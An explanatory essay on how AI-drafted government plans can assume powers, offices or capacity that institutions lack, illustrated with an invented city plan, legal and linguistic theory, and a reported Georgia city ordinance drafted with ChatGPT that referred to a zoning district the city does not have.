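# AI-written plans that assume powers institutions do not have, and how to detect them

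## What it means for a plan to assume a power that does not exist

AI chatbots can turn a one-line request into a full government plan, with steps, deadlines and a body responsible for each. Such a plan may be impossible to carry out even if every fact in it is true, because a step may depend on an office that was never set up, a legal power that the responsible official does not have, or forty inspectors in a city that employs six. Officials made this mistake long before chatbots existed, but a chatbot can write a plausible plan containing it in seconds, for a reader who may not know the local law.

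*Institutional power* is the ability, given by law or by an organisation's rules, to change what others may or must do. A planning board that rezones a field changes what the owner may build there. A newspaper can campaign for houses on the same field, and may well succeed, but it cannot change anyone's legal position. People in private organisations can hold such powers too. For example, company rules may allow a finance director to block a purchase.

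In law, a public body's *competence* is the range of matters on which it may lawfully act. A school board, however well run, has no competence over bus fares, and if it tried to set them, a court could strike the decision down as *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". A body with competence over a subject may still lack some powers over it. For example, a health department may deal with housing conditions and have the right to enter a damp flat, yet have no right to make the landlord repair it. Each power needs its own *enabling provision*, the legal text that gives it to that body.

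*Administrative capacity* is the staff, money, data, skills and time that a body needs to do what it is allowed to do. A legislature can grant a power without ever funding its use.

An *assumed power* is a power or capacity that a plan relies on without saying so and that does not exist. In some plans, the institution or legal category itself does not exist. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that a city manager in Kingsland, Georgia, used ChatGPT to draft an ordinance with a zoning district that the city does not have. In other plans, the institution exists but lacks the power. This is harder to notice because anyone who looks up the institution will find that it is real and has a list of duties. In still other plans, the institution has the power but lacks the money or staff to use it on the scale the plan requires. A lawyer could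 readily approve a step of this last kind because the institution has the legal authority to take it.

### The Northport plan

Northport is an invented city. Its council wants rented homes to be warmer in winter, and a language model drafts this plan:

1. The health department orders landlords to fit heat pumps.
2. The tenants' ombudsman fines those who refuse.
3. The department matches addresses against the state benefits register.
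4. Inspectors visit 12,000 homes in 60 working days.
5. The council asks the state legislature for power to cap heating charges.

Northport lacks some of the powers the plan assumes, though every step looks equally solid on the page. The health department may inspect rented homes and issue notices, but it cannot order works. The city has no tenants' ombudsman. The benefits register belongs to the state, and the city does not have the state's consent, which it needs to use the register. The health department employs six inspectors, who each manage five visits a day.

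Step 1 names a real department acting on a subject within its remit, but no law authorizes the department to issue this order. A landlord could ignore the order because it would not be legally binding. The city could limit the step to what the law allows, by sending notices about cold homes, or seek a change in the law.

Step 2 relies on an ombudsman who does not exist. Setting up an ombudsman's office would not be enough, because the office would also need the power to fine, and many real ombudsmen can only investigate complaints and recommend a remedy. The order in step 1 also has no legal force, so even an ombudsman with full powers could not punish landlords for refusing it.

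In step 3 the department and the register both exist, but the department lacks a permission that somebody else controls. This fits better as a case of a real body without the power than as a lack of capacity. Although data are part of capacity, a larger budget would not give the department access to the register. The problem is also easier to fix than the one in step 1, because the state can agree to access without a new statute.

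Step 4 is lawful, because the department may inspect homes. It fails on arithmetic:

6 inspectors × 5 visits a day × 60 days = 1,800 visits

Northport's six inspectors can visit 1,800 homes in 60 working days, or 15% of the 12,000 in the plan. Even that figure is generous, because it leaves no time for illness, second visits or tenants who are out. To reach every home in 60 days, Northport would need 40 inspectors, 34 more than it has. The present six would need 400 working days, more than a year and a half. Unlike the other failures, this one is a matter of degree. Northport could still carry out part of the step by visiting the 1,800 coldest homes, whereas a city without an ombudsman cannot collect any of the ombudsman's fines.

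### Assumed and proposed powers

Northport's council has no power to cap heating charges, just as its health department has no power to order heat pumps. Step 5 is still sound, because in it the council only asks the state legislature for that power. The legislature is entitled to grant it, and the council needs no special authority to ask. The legislature may well refuse, but that would not be a defect in the plan, since the council would still have carried out step 5.

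A power of this sort is a *proposed power*. It does not exist yet, and the plan openly asks someone entitled to create it to do so. A few words can determine whether a plan proposes a power or assumes it. If the model had written "the council caps heating charges", step 5 would have had the same fault as step 1. Step 1 would have been sound if it had said "the council asks the state legislature to let the health department order heat pumps". Northport's law is the same in every version. A reviewer who flagged every power that does not yet exist would flag most proposals for reform, since asking for new powers is a normal part of policymaking.

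A step that openly asks for a missing power is sound only if the request goes to a body that can grant it. The health department cannot vote itself a power to order building works. Asking for a power also does not create it. If a sixth step had the council capping charges the following month, before the legislature had answered, the plan would again assume a power the council does not have. Even if the request in step 5 succeeded, it would not fix step 1, because a power over charges does not cover building works.

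A real proposal can state its legal route and still not explain how part of it would work. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) describes a state constitutional amendment, planned by Assembly member Maggy Krell, that would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. The amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both houses, then a public vote. It would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human decisions, but Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that this had happened. On this evidence, the drafters have left a gap in the plan rather than assumed a power that does not exist, since the courts might take on the job.

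### How governments use language models for drafting

How much this matters in practice depends partly on how often officials use AI to draft documents. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, six in ten said they used AI at least once a day, and 40 per cent used it to write and edit statements, memos and reports, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Both chambers of Congress have approved chatbots for official work, and staff use them to draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. House guidance allows staff to use AI to help with a bill but not to finalise it. No one the reporters asked knew of a staff member who had been formally disciplined for breaking either chamber's rules. An adviser quoted in The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House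 office that writes US laws* (2026) said the House's own drafting lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write them.

Federal agencies have begun to use AI models to draft rules, which bind people directly. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. At a staff demonstration, Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a planned rule. One attendee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time.

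State legislatures are using AI more too. A survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, cited in the newsletter State of the Art, found that AI use among legislative staff rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes South Dakota lawmakers who use models for more than wording. One representative runs all his bill drafts through Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and he helped a colleague use it to fit a property tax bill into the state's existing tax law. That is a legal check, which ought to reveal a missing power. But John McCullough, head of the state's Legislative Research Council, whose lawyers review every bill, is not convinced that any AI tool can reliably find conflicts with existing law. When he asked one an obscure legislative question, it cited a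 South Dakota law that does not exist.

The evidence is patchier for cities and counties, whose legal powers are often narrow. The New York State Association of Counties found that 63% of 299 county employees used a generative AI tool. The MJ reported that more than four in five councils in a survey by Britain's Local Government Association used such tools, for instance to create content and reports. Tech Policy Press describes local government workers who used AI mostly for writing, summarising and meeting notes. Checking seems uneven. In a survey discussed by ICMA, the association of American city and county managers, 28% of respondents said that nobody, or hardly anybody, reviewed the AI's results.

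All these figures are self-reported, and "use" can mean anything from a web search to a finished bill. Software that detects machine writing gives lower numbers. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from before 2021 and machine-written versions of them. Classifying whole documents, it flagged 2.1% of written statements to the UK Parliament in the first four months of 2026, compared with 0.1% in 2021. It flagged 6.5% of motions in the Swedish parliament, which are members' own proposals, in the 2025–26 session. The researchers searched for acknowledgements of AI use and found none.

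In the United States, text flagged as AI-written appears mostly outside laws and regulations. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record through Pangram, a commercial detector, which flagged a quarter of recent documents. Most of these were extensions of remarks, the tributes and commentary that members add in writing. Pangram flagged only about 3% of floor speeches. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) applied the same detector to ten streams of American and Chinese government documents. Four showed significant signs of AI writing by 2026, including releases from the Chinese regulator that writes many of the country's rules on generative AI. A sample of AI-related documents from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, showed no sign of it.

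That last result offers limited reassurance. The detector examines published text, after lawyers and managers have rewritten it, and a step that relies on a missing power can remain even when all the wording has changed. None of these counts measures how often that happens.

Guidance for officials does not yet address this problem either. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) judge that drafting is perhaps what the models currently do best in policymaking. Their list of risks covers inaccuracy (including invented sources and figures), bias, exposed data, fading skills and dependence on outside systems, but not plans that get the facts right while assuming powers that do not exist.

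## Theory: why this is a different fault from a false statement

A *factual hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as true, such as an invented court case. A checker can find one by comparing each sentence of a text with the record. The Northport plan contains very little that can be checked this way. In a plan, "The tenants' ombudsman fines those who refuse" is an instruction, not a report that an ombudsman has fined anyone, and instructions are neither true nor false. The grammar doesn't show this, because an ordinary statement can serve as an order. The lecture notes *Philosophy of Language* list "You will shut the door" alongside "Shut the door" as forms an order might take.

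The checker could instead treat the step as a prediction and mark it false when no fines arrive, but by then the plan has already failed. Predictions can also turn out false for reasons unrelated to powers, for instance because every landlord complied.

### What a sentence takes for granted

The sentence still presupposes that the ombudsman exists. A *presupposition* is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. Simons (2010), in *Presupposing*, treats the technical term as close to the everyday one and traces the topic to the logician Gottlob Frege in 1892. The best-known example is a remark about the present king of France. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that since France has no king, the question of the remark's truth does not arise, so it is neither true nor false. Others say that it is false. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, declines to choose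 between these views, and a reviewer of plans need not choose either, because the remark is defective on both.

Denying a sentence usually leaves its presuppositions in place. "The ombudsman fines landlords" and "the ombudsman does not fine landlords" both presuppose that there is an ombudsman. Someone who asks only which of the two is right has already accepted that the office exists.

Suppose a speaker says "All Fred's children are asleep" to people who did not know that Fred had any. Normally nobody objects, and from then on everyone in the conversation takes it for granted that he has children. Lewis calls this the *rule of accommodation*. If a remark needs a presupposition that is not yet in place, then, other things being equal and within limits, making the remark puts it in place. An objection can stop this, as when somebody answers a remark about "the king of France" with "But France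 has three kings!"

A reader who sees "the tenants' ombudsman" in step 2 is likely to likewise assume that Northport has one. If a later step mentioned the ombudsman's annual report, the reader would be even more convinced that the office exists, although nobody had stated that it does. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models accept or challenge such assumptions.

Accommodation is probably limited by what listeners already believe. *Philosophy of Language* raises the question of whether listeners, who readily fill a gap in their beliefs, will also give up a belief they already hold. A clerk who has worked in Northport's housing office for ten years believes the city has no ombudsman, and would probably object to a plan that relies on one. A newcomer who has no belief either way is less likely to object, and may also be more likely than the clerk to ask a chatbot for a plan.

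Lewis contrasts conversation with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls (pitches outside the strike zone). If he walks after only three, that does not create a fourth. The law works in much the same way in Northport, where landlords will still owe no fines even if everyone at a council meeting takes the ombudsman for granted.

Some speakers, though, can change the legal position by speaking. Lewis imagines two people, one of whom controls the other. When the person in control says that something is permissible, it becomes permissible, but the subordinate cannot make it permissible by saying the same words. Likewise, a legislature can give a health department a power by enacting a law that says the department has it, but saying so in a plan does not create the power.

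One of Lewis's examples is about a plan. Two people are working out how to steal plutonium, and one says, "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate." The remark presupposes a car and a gate. If the plan had no car before, it has one now, and the plotters must get it. But they take the gate to be there already. A proposed power is like the car, because the planners know they still have to obtain it. An assumed power is like the side gate if the plant doesn't have one.

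The linguistic concept of presupposition explains step 2 better than step 1. "The health department does not order landlords to fit heat pumps" assumes that the department exists, but it does not suggest that the department could have given the order. The power in step 1 is a condition for the act to succeed, and philosophers of language and law have studied such conditions separately.

### Acts that fail without the right standing

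Some utterances, such as "I bet you sixpence", "I name this ship" and "I appoint you", do something instead of describing it. The philosopher J. L. Austin called them *performatives*. They are not true or false, but they can go wrong, and *How to do things with Words* sets out how. There must be an accepted procedure with a certain effect, the people and circumstances must be right for it, and the participants must carry it out correctly and completely. If any of these conditions fails, the act *misfires* and is void. Austin distinguishes misfires from *abuses*, in which the act is still performed, such as a promise that the speaker does not intend to keep.

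In Austin's best-known example, a man smashes the bottle against a ship and announces "I name this ship the *Mr. Stalin*". Nobody had appointed him to name it, so the ship has no new name, but the man has not said anything false. Austin notes that lawyers already have terms for such cases, including "ultra vires". He also suggests that the remark about the king of France is "not so much false as void", and compares it to bequeathing something one does not own. Steps 1 and 2 have the same kind of fault. Step 1 lacks a power and step 2 lacks an office, and neither fault is a false report.

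A void act can still have consequences. Austin points out that a bigamist's second wedding does not marry him but does make him guilty of bigamy. If Northport's health department sent its order, some landlords would probably fit heat pumps because the letter looked official, and some might later sue for the cost. The plan could warm many homes this way even though the department never had the power it claimed.

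Hart explains why a search for illegality also misses the fault in *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Some laws impose duties, and anyone who breaks one commits a wrong. Other laws confer powers, for example by setting out how to make a will or how a council makes by-laws. People who do not meet the conditions of a power-conferring law commit no offence, but they fail to produce the legal result. Under English law, a will without enough witnesses is void, but its author has broken no rule.

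Step 1 can therefore fail even if no law forbids the health department from ordering heat pumps. A lawyer who looked only for prohibitions would find none and might approve the step. But the department needs an enabling provision, and nothing in the plan's text indicates where one should be.

Hart's example of a county court shows that an order can be invalid even when everything the judge says is true. Under an Act of 1959, English county courts could try claims to recover land only if the land's net annual value was no more than £100. If a judge decides a case about land above that limit, a higher court can quash the order because the county court had no power to make it, even if the judge got both the law and the facts right. In Hart's words, the fault lies in the judge's "saying or ordering of it", not in what he said, so a fact-checker could find no error in the judgment.

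In *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences*, Kramer argues that Hart overstated the contrast between invalidity and punishment. The law makes some contracts with minors invalid partly to deter adults from exploiting minors, so invalidity can work much like a penalty. The objection does not apply to the county court case, but it is a reason not to treat a void order as a harmless mistake, because rules that limit officials' powers may exist to restrain those officials.

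The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld had supplied a vocabulary for all this in 1913. A *power*, as Kramer summarises his definition, is an ability to change legal relationships through some course of conduct. Its opposite is a *disability*. Each has a counterpart in another person's position:

| If the health department has | then the landlord has |
|---|---|
| a power to order heat pumps | a liability: the order can change the landlord's duties |
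| a disability as to heat pumps | an immunity: the order cannot change them |

Northport's landlords have the immunity, so the gap in step 1 is not only a flaw in the city's paperwork but also gives them a legal position they can defend in court.

Under Hohfeld's very broad definition, somebody who commits a crime exercises a power, because they change a legal relationship by becoming liable to arrest. Kramer sets out a narrower reading of what Hart meant, taken from the legal theorist Visa Kurki. On this reading, people have a power only if they can act intending to produce a legal result, and acting with that intention helps produce it. Plans require the narrower sense because their steps are things that officials set out to do.

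### When one act counts as another

In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned the idea of institutional power into formal logic. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, restate their account and use it to specify systems of interacting software agents. The central idea is that within an institution one act can *count as* another. Banging a table with a mallet counts as closing the meeting, if the person who bangs it is in the chair. Jones and Sergot introduced a special arrow for this relation, and a rule that gives someone a power can take this form:

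Eₓ A ⇒ₛ F

Here Eₓ A means that person or body *x* brings about A, and the arrow means "counts, in institution *s*, as". If the rule holds and *x* brings about A, then F is the case within that institution. For example, if *x* is the chair, A is the bang of the mallet and F is the closing of the meeting, then the chair's bang closes the meeting. A visitor can make the same noise with the mallet, but the meeting goes on because no rule connects the visitor's bang with F.

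For step 1, let *x* be the health department, A the posting of a letter headed "Order", and F a duty on the landlord to fit a heat pump. The department can post the letter at any time, but no rule in Northport's law makes posting it create the duty.

The gap is hard to see in the plan's wording because "orders" can mean either A or F. Artikis and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity in auctions, where "she made a bid" may mean that she raised her hand or that she changed the current price. They resolve it by calling an action *valid* at a given time only if the agent had the power to perform it then. Many of the most common verbs in government plans, including "fine", "license", "approve" and "require", are ambiguous in this way.

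The small *s* matters too, because the same letter from the same sort of department may create a duty in one city and none in another. The same step can therefore be sound in the first city and fail in Northport.

Artikis and colleagues also distinguish power from physical ability and from permission. A licensing officer whose manager has told her to stop issuing licences may still have the legal power to issue one, so a licence she issues could be valid even though she disobeyed an instruction. Conversely, a junior clerk may be permitted to sign a licence for practice, but the signature has no legal effect. Someone who asks "is the department allowed to do this?" may mean either permission or power, and can get a correct answer about the one they didn't mean.

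### What makes a plan valid

None of this deals with step 4, which is lawful but fails for lack of inspectors. A definition from research on automated planning covers both kinds of obstacle. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) uses this definition to test language models on tasks with hidden planning rules.

Their planning task has five parts: a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a starting state, a set of goal states, and a function γ (gamma). Given a state and an action, γ gives the state that follows. For some combinations γ has no value at all, and the action is then not *applicable* in that state. Suppose a plan consists of actions a₁, a₂ and so on. It is *executable* if each action is applicable in the state that the previous one left behind, so that for every step t

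stateₜ = γ(stateₜ₋₁, aₜ)

has a value. It is *valid* if, in addition, the last state is one of the goal states.

A *precondition* of a step is something that must hold before the step can be carried out. An *infeasible plan* has at least one step with a precondition that does not hold and that no earlier step brings about. The goal may still be achievable in another way. Northport, for example, may well have lawful ways to make rented homes warmer, even though this plan is not one of them.

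The definition covers Northport's different failures. When a model submits a complete plan, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues class it as malformed if a step names an object that does not exist. They would have to class a plan that names the ombudsman the same way. Preconditions can also be numerical. In one of their tasks, a server can take on more work only while its load is below its capacity, and an inspector's working day sets the same kind of limit. When a model instead acts step by step, they treat an inapplicable action as fatal to the run, reasoning that in real use it would be "unsafe, illegal or physically impossible".

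They also warn against judging a plan by its outcome, because a run can reach its goal after an illegal step. For example, if enough Northport landlords obeyed the void order, a survey might show warmer homes and make the plan look successful.

### One condition for every step

The legal accounts explain what a body needs before its act can have a legal effect, and the planning definition adds that these things must be in place when the body acts. Together they give a condition that none of these works states in full. A step can be carried out only if, when its turn comes:

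1. the body that is to act exists;
2. it holds the power that the act requires;
3. the legal conditions for using that power hold, such as consents, notices and hearings;
4. it has enough administrative capacity.

Northport's five steps come out as follows.

| Step | Body exists | Holds the power | Legal conditions hold | Enough capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Department orders heat pumps | Yes | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |
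| 2. Ombudsman fines landlords | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| 3. Department matches addresses against the register | Yes | Yes, if the state consents | No, the state has not consented | Not known |
| 4. Inspectors visit 12,000 homes in 60 working days | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, enough for 1,800 |
| 5. Council asks for a power to cap charges | Yes | Yes, anyone may ask | Yes | Yes |

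The third part of the condition describes step 3 more exactly than calling it a missing power does. Austin's example of a bet that nobody accepts is a close parallel. The person offering the bet has done everything right, but there is no bet until someone accepts it.

An entry of "does not arise" does not count as a pass. If Northport set up an ombudsman's office, step 2 would still have to pass the tests in the other three columns. A reviewer who stops at the first "no" in each row may report only one of several defects.

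The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Steps have other kinds of preconditions, such as a supply of heat pumps that fit the buildings. A plan can also pass on every row and still miss its goal. If Northport deleted steps 1 to 4, it could carry out the remaining plan, but that plan would be one letter to the state legislature and would not make any home warmer. A reviewer has to check whether the plan still meets its goal, as well as checking the steps, because an easy way to remove assumed powers from a draft is to remove everything ambitious.

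The condition defines the fault, but only tests and case reports can show how common it is in AI-written plans.

### Could it be an ordinary hallucination after all?

A sceptic could say that this is an ordinary factual error. Step 2 works only if Northport has a tenants' ombudsman, and it doesn't have one. On this view, the model made much the same mistake as when it invents a court case, and a better fact-checker would catch both.

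A reviewer can indeed restate any assumed power as a false sentence, which would be a factual hallucination if it appeared in the plan. For example, a draft might state that "section 12 of the housing code lets the department order heat pumps" when section 12 does no such thing. But the Northport plan contains no such sentence. Someone has to infer it by asking what must be true for the step to work, and that is most of the work of finding the fault. A checker who is given only the sentences on the page won't ask that question.

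An assumed power also takes more work to disprove than a false statement such as an invented court case. The case has a name, so one search may be enough to show that it is missing from the records. Step 1 cites nothing, so to show that the department lacks the power, a reviewer must consider every provision that might confer it, including broadly worded ones about public health.

The two faults also differ in how an editor can repair them. An editor can correct the false statement by replacing the invented case with a real one. Adding the true sentence "The city has no tenants' ombudsman" to the Northport plan would make the plan more accurate, but step 2 would still be impossible. To repair that step, someone has to change what a body is supposed to do.

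Finally, a plan can assume a power that nobody believes exists. Lewis points out that his two plotters may be planning the theft only to show that the plant needs better security, in which case they do not expect to carry it out. Similarly, an official who knows that Northport has no ombudsman could write step 2 as a training exercise, or in the hope that nobody would check, and the step would have the same defect. The defect is therefore in the plan, whatever its author believed, and a reviewer can identify it without deciding whether language models have beliefs.

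Although the two faults are different, they may well share some causes inside a model. If so, training a model not to invent facts could also reduce how often it assumes powers that institutions do not have.

### Reforms that need new powers

Another worry is that the condition would rule out reform, which so often needs powers that nobody yet has.

The answer is in the words "when its turn comes". A power has to exist by the time a step uses it, and an earlier step may create it. Institutions do this constantly. Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, note that some officials have the power to appoint people to roles that carry powers of their own, or to make and change laws. Suppose, contrary to the facts so far, that state law lets Northport create an ombudsman who can fine landlords. Then the city could write:

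1. The council passes an ordinance that creates a tenants' ombudsman with power to fine landlords who ignore a valid notice.
2. The council funds the office and appoints the ombudsman.
3. The ombudsman fines landlords who ignore a valid notice.

The third step is not applicable at the start, but it is after the first two, provided that the office has enough staff and the health department has issued valid notices. If the drafter moves the third step to the top, the plan becomes infeasible. Checking whether each sentence is true would give the same result for both versions, because they contain the same sentences. Austin gives similar examples, such as voting for a candidate who has not yet been nominated.

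A plan can create new powers, but its first step has to use a power that somebody already holds. If state law did not let the council create such an ombudsman, the plan would have to begin with the legislature.

At that point the planning definition fits less well, because γ gives exactly one next state for each applicable action. When a council asks a legislature for a power, there are at least two possible results, and the council controls neither. A careful plan would therefore have one set of steps in case the legislature agrees and another in case it refuses. A plan that lists "the legislature grants the power" as its second step presents the legislature's decision as an action the council can take.

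### Where the line stays blurred

Sometimes the wording leaves it unclear whether a plan assumes a power or proposes one. "Heating charges are capped from October" could mean that the council will cap them on its own authority, or that it hopes the legislature will do so by then. Austin describes a similar uncertainty about the word "go", which can be an order, advice or a plea. A reviewer can only ask the drafter. If the drafter is a chatbot, its answer may not show what it meant in the first version, even if it helps clarify the next one.

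Acts without legal authority can also have legal effect for a time. Hart explains that a court order that exceeds the court's jurisdiction remains in force until a higher court sets it aside, because public order would suffer if people could ignore court orders they thought invalid. Where the law treats an official's decision the same way, a plan could rely for years on a power that a court would deny if anyone challenged it. Some procedures even begin with an unauthorized act, as in Austin's example of the footballer who first picked up the ball and ran with it, and got away with it.

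The hardest cases involve powers that nobody has tested. Suppose Northport's housing code let the health department "take reasonable steps to protect tenants from cold". Competent lawyers could disagree about whether that covers an order to fit a heat pump, which may cost a landlord thousands. Austin thought such cases unavoidable, because past uses of a procedure don't settle every new one. Once a court decides, its ruling tends to bind later cases.

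Whether the health department had the power before the ruling is partly a philosophical question. Lewis describes two views of the score in baseball. The score may be what the rules make it, so that a scoreboard can be wrong, or it may be whatever the official scoreboard shows. He compares the second view to legal realism, and does not say which is right for baseball. On the first view, the department either had the power all along or never had it. On the second, there was no settled answer until the court ruled.

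The city's lawyers need not resolve this before they review a draft. They can enter an untested power in the table as "disputed", which is more accurate than "yes" or "no". A plan can address the doubt, for example by having the department seek a ruling before it sends the first order and by including a cheaper measure in case it loses. A plan that schedules 12,000 orders for the spring without mentioning the doubt relies on a judgment that no court has yet given.

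## Case reports: a city ordinance, invented sources and an AI shopkeeper

In the autumn of 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, sent his whole ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh's article in Transformer, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), therefore shows in unusual detail how a chatbot's drafts became law. One of those laws relied on something the city did not have.

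### From prompt to ordinance in Kingsland

Kingsland has about 20,000 residents. In late 2025 Spell heard that a data center might come to the city, which had no building standards for one. He found rules that officials had proposed in DeKalb County, which includes about a tenth of Atlanta. On 23 December he gave them to ChatGPT and told it to "rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. According to Transformer, it wrote and edited most of the final document, including the rules on water, noise and generator testing.

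The council passed the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member who did not know who had written it called it "really good work".

Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), the AI Governance Institute's summary of Hsieh's findings, reports that some sessions in the transcripts lasted as little as three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda. One anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed. Before the votes, nobody told the council that ChatGPT had written the texts.

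For the data center ordinance, though, a likelier explanation than haste is that nobody had the job of comparing the draft with the city's list of zoning districts. That comparison would have taken minutes, and almost eleven weeks passed between the first draft and the vote. Kingsland has a small staff, and Spell often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees using AI output without "adapting it to their local context".

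### The zone that the code lacks

The ordinance allowed data centers larger than 100,000 square feet only in light industrial and "heavy industrial" zones. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), which also draws on Hsieh's findings, reports that Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district.

The code's list of districts supports this. The City of Kingsland's *Establishment of Districts* has 21 entries, from single-family homes to "Tiny Home Neighborhoods". The two industrial districts are I-L, for wholesale and light industry, and I-G, for general industry. The latest amendment noted under the list dates from May 2025, seven months before Spell's prompt.

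The list is incomplete, however. Zoneomics' *Use Requirements by Zoning Districts*, a copy of the chapter on what owners may do in each district, includes a C-1A "Commercial Corridor District" that the list omits. A district's absence from the list is strong evidence, though not proof, that it does not exist, so a careful reviewer would also check the rules for industrial land and the official zoning map, which the code makes a public record.

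Comparing the ordinance's terms with the code's shows roughly what such a review involves. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) is the source for the ordinance's terms.

| Term in the ordinance | Nearest match in Kingsland's code | What a reviewer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Light industrial | I-L, Wholesale and Light Industrial | The district exists |
| Heavy industrial | I-G, General Industrial | No district has this name |
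| Special Land Use Permit | "Special exception", "special permit use" | Ask whether these are the same thing |
| Major data center | None | The ordinance creates and defines the category |

The last row shows why a reviewer cannot just flag every unfamiliar term. Kingsland's law had no "major data center" category before March 2026, but the council had the power to create one, and the ordinance defined it. The council could also have created a heavy industrial district, but the ordinance referred to one as if it already existed, much as the plotters in Lewis's example assume the plant has a side gate.

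The "Special Land Use Permit" in the third row may be only another name for an approval already in the code. The chapters on districts and their uses refer to special exceptions, special permit uses and special uses, which the city council decides. If the permit is something different, the ordinance requires a permit that the code has no procedure for issuing, and a developer would have nowhere to apply.

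One official might have read "heavy industrial" as I-G, which is probably what a sensible drafter would have meant. Another could have held that, since no land in Kingsland is zoned heavy industrial, large data centers could go only on I-L land. An owner of I-G land could not have known from the text which reading the city would adopt. Under the four-part condition, the council has the power to grant permits, but one of the situations in which it is supposed to use that power can never arise. The damage is limited because the light industrial half of the rule still works. Changing "heavy industrial" to "general industrial" would probably have fixed the rule.

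ChatGPT may have carried the phrase "heavy industrial" over from DeKalb's rules. Spell had asked only for a rewrite, and DeKalb divides its land differently. A planning document from DeKalb County (2026) refers to office-institutional and office-distribution districts, neither of which is on Kingsland's list, so whoever adapted the text had to translate the district names. But that document is a later version, from January 2026, and may differ from what Spell pasted in December. ChatGPT could equally have added "heavy industrial" because it usually accompanies "light industrial", or a person could have added it while editing. Determining which happened would require comparing the pasted text with ChatGPT's first draft and the final ordinance.

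DeKalb's rules were also only a proposal when Spell found them. The county's commissioners unanimously rejected them on 23 June 2026 after about a year of discussion, as WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) reports. Kingsland had therefore adapted a text that had never been in force in DeKalb, so no official there had tried to apply it.

### A power that the ordinance created

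The ordinance required data centers to use closed-loop cooling, which reuses water instead of constantly drawing a fresh supply. It also gave the city manager the power to waive that requirement. The requirement was new, so no such waiver could have existed before.

The manager's power to grant exceptions is a different matter from the missing zone. A council that makes a rule can usually also decide who may grant exceptions to it. If Kingsland validly adopted the ordinance, the ordinance itself gave the manager that power on adoption, so a reviewer looking for assumed powers should not flag the clause.

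The waiver is also questionable because the official who gained the power had prompted ChatGPT for the draft and submitted the result to the council. Raw Story does not say whether he asked for the waiver or ChatGPT added it unprompted. Either way, a council that knew how the text was written might have wanted to discuss that clause before voting.

DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* allows a developer to use something other than a closed loop if the equipment is "shown to decrease water usage" and the county's Department of Watershed Management approves it. The decision therefore goes to a specialist body with a stated criterion, whereas Kingsland gave it to a general manager. He could lawfully sign a waiver, but a purely legal review would miss the question of administrative capacity, which is whether he had the engineering advice to judge one.

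### The hearing that may have been required

Kingsland held no public hearing before the March vote. Georgia law requires one before a zoning decision, according to Raw Story's report on Hsieh's article. Spell says a hearing may not have been necessary.

Much depends on whether the ordinance was a zoning decision. Kingsland's code defines that term as final council action that, among other things, adopts or repeals a zoning ordinance or changes the text of the city's zoning law. The data center ordinance specified which zones could have large facilities and how far they had to be from homes, which on a plain reading is zoning. A defender of Spell's view could answer that the ordinance set separate standards for one kind of building and didn't change the zoning law's text. That argument seems weaker, since the definition also covers adopting a zoning ordinance, but a court might disagree.

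In the spring, the city had sounded less sure of its position. In a public notice quoted by News4JAX, it said staff had looked at whether further steps "could have or should have been taken" before the ordinance passed. The city manager apologised in the same notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight". A reviewer should record the hearing as "disputed", as with an untested power.

If the law did require a hearing, the lack of one was the ordinance's most serious problem, since the missing zone affects only one phrase. Without a required hearing, the whole ordinance could be invalid, including the manager's waiver, because the council would have acted before meeting a legal condition for acting. Even a close reading of the draft would not reveal this problem, because it depends on whether the council held a hearing before voting.

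It is also harder to blame on ChatGPT, since organising a hearing is the city's job. Spell had asked for an ordinance, and a more careful assistant might have added that adopting one could require a hearing. Anyone who wants to test these models needs to decide whether a good answer should include such a warning unprompted.

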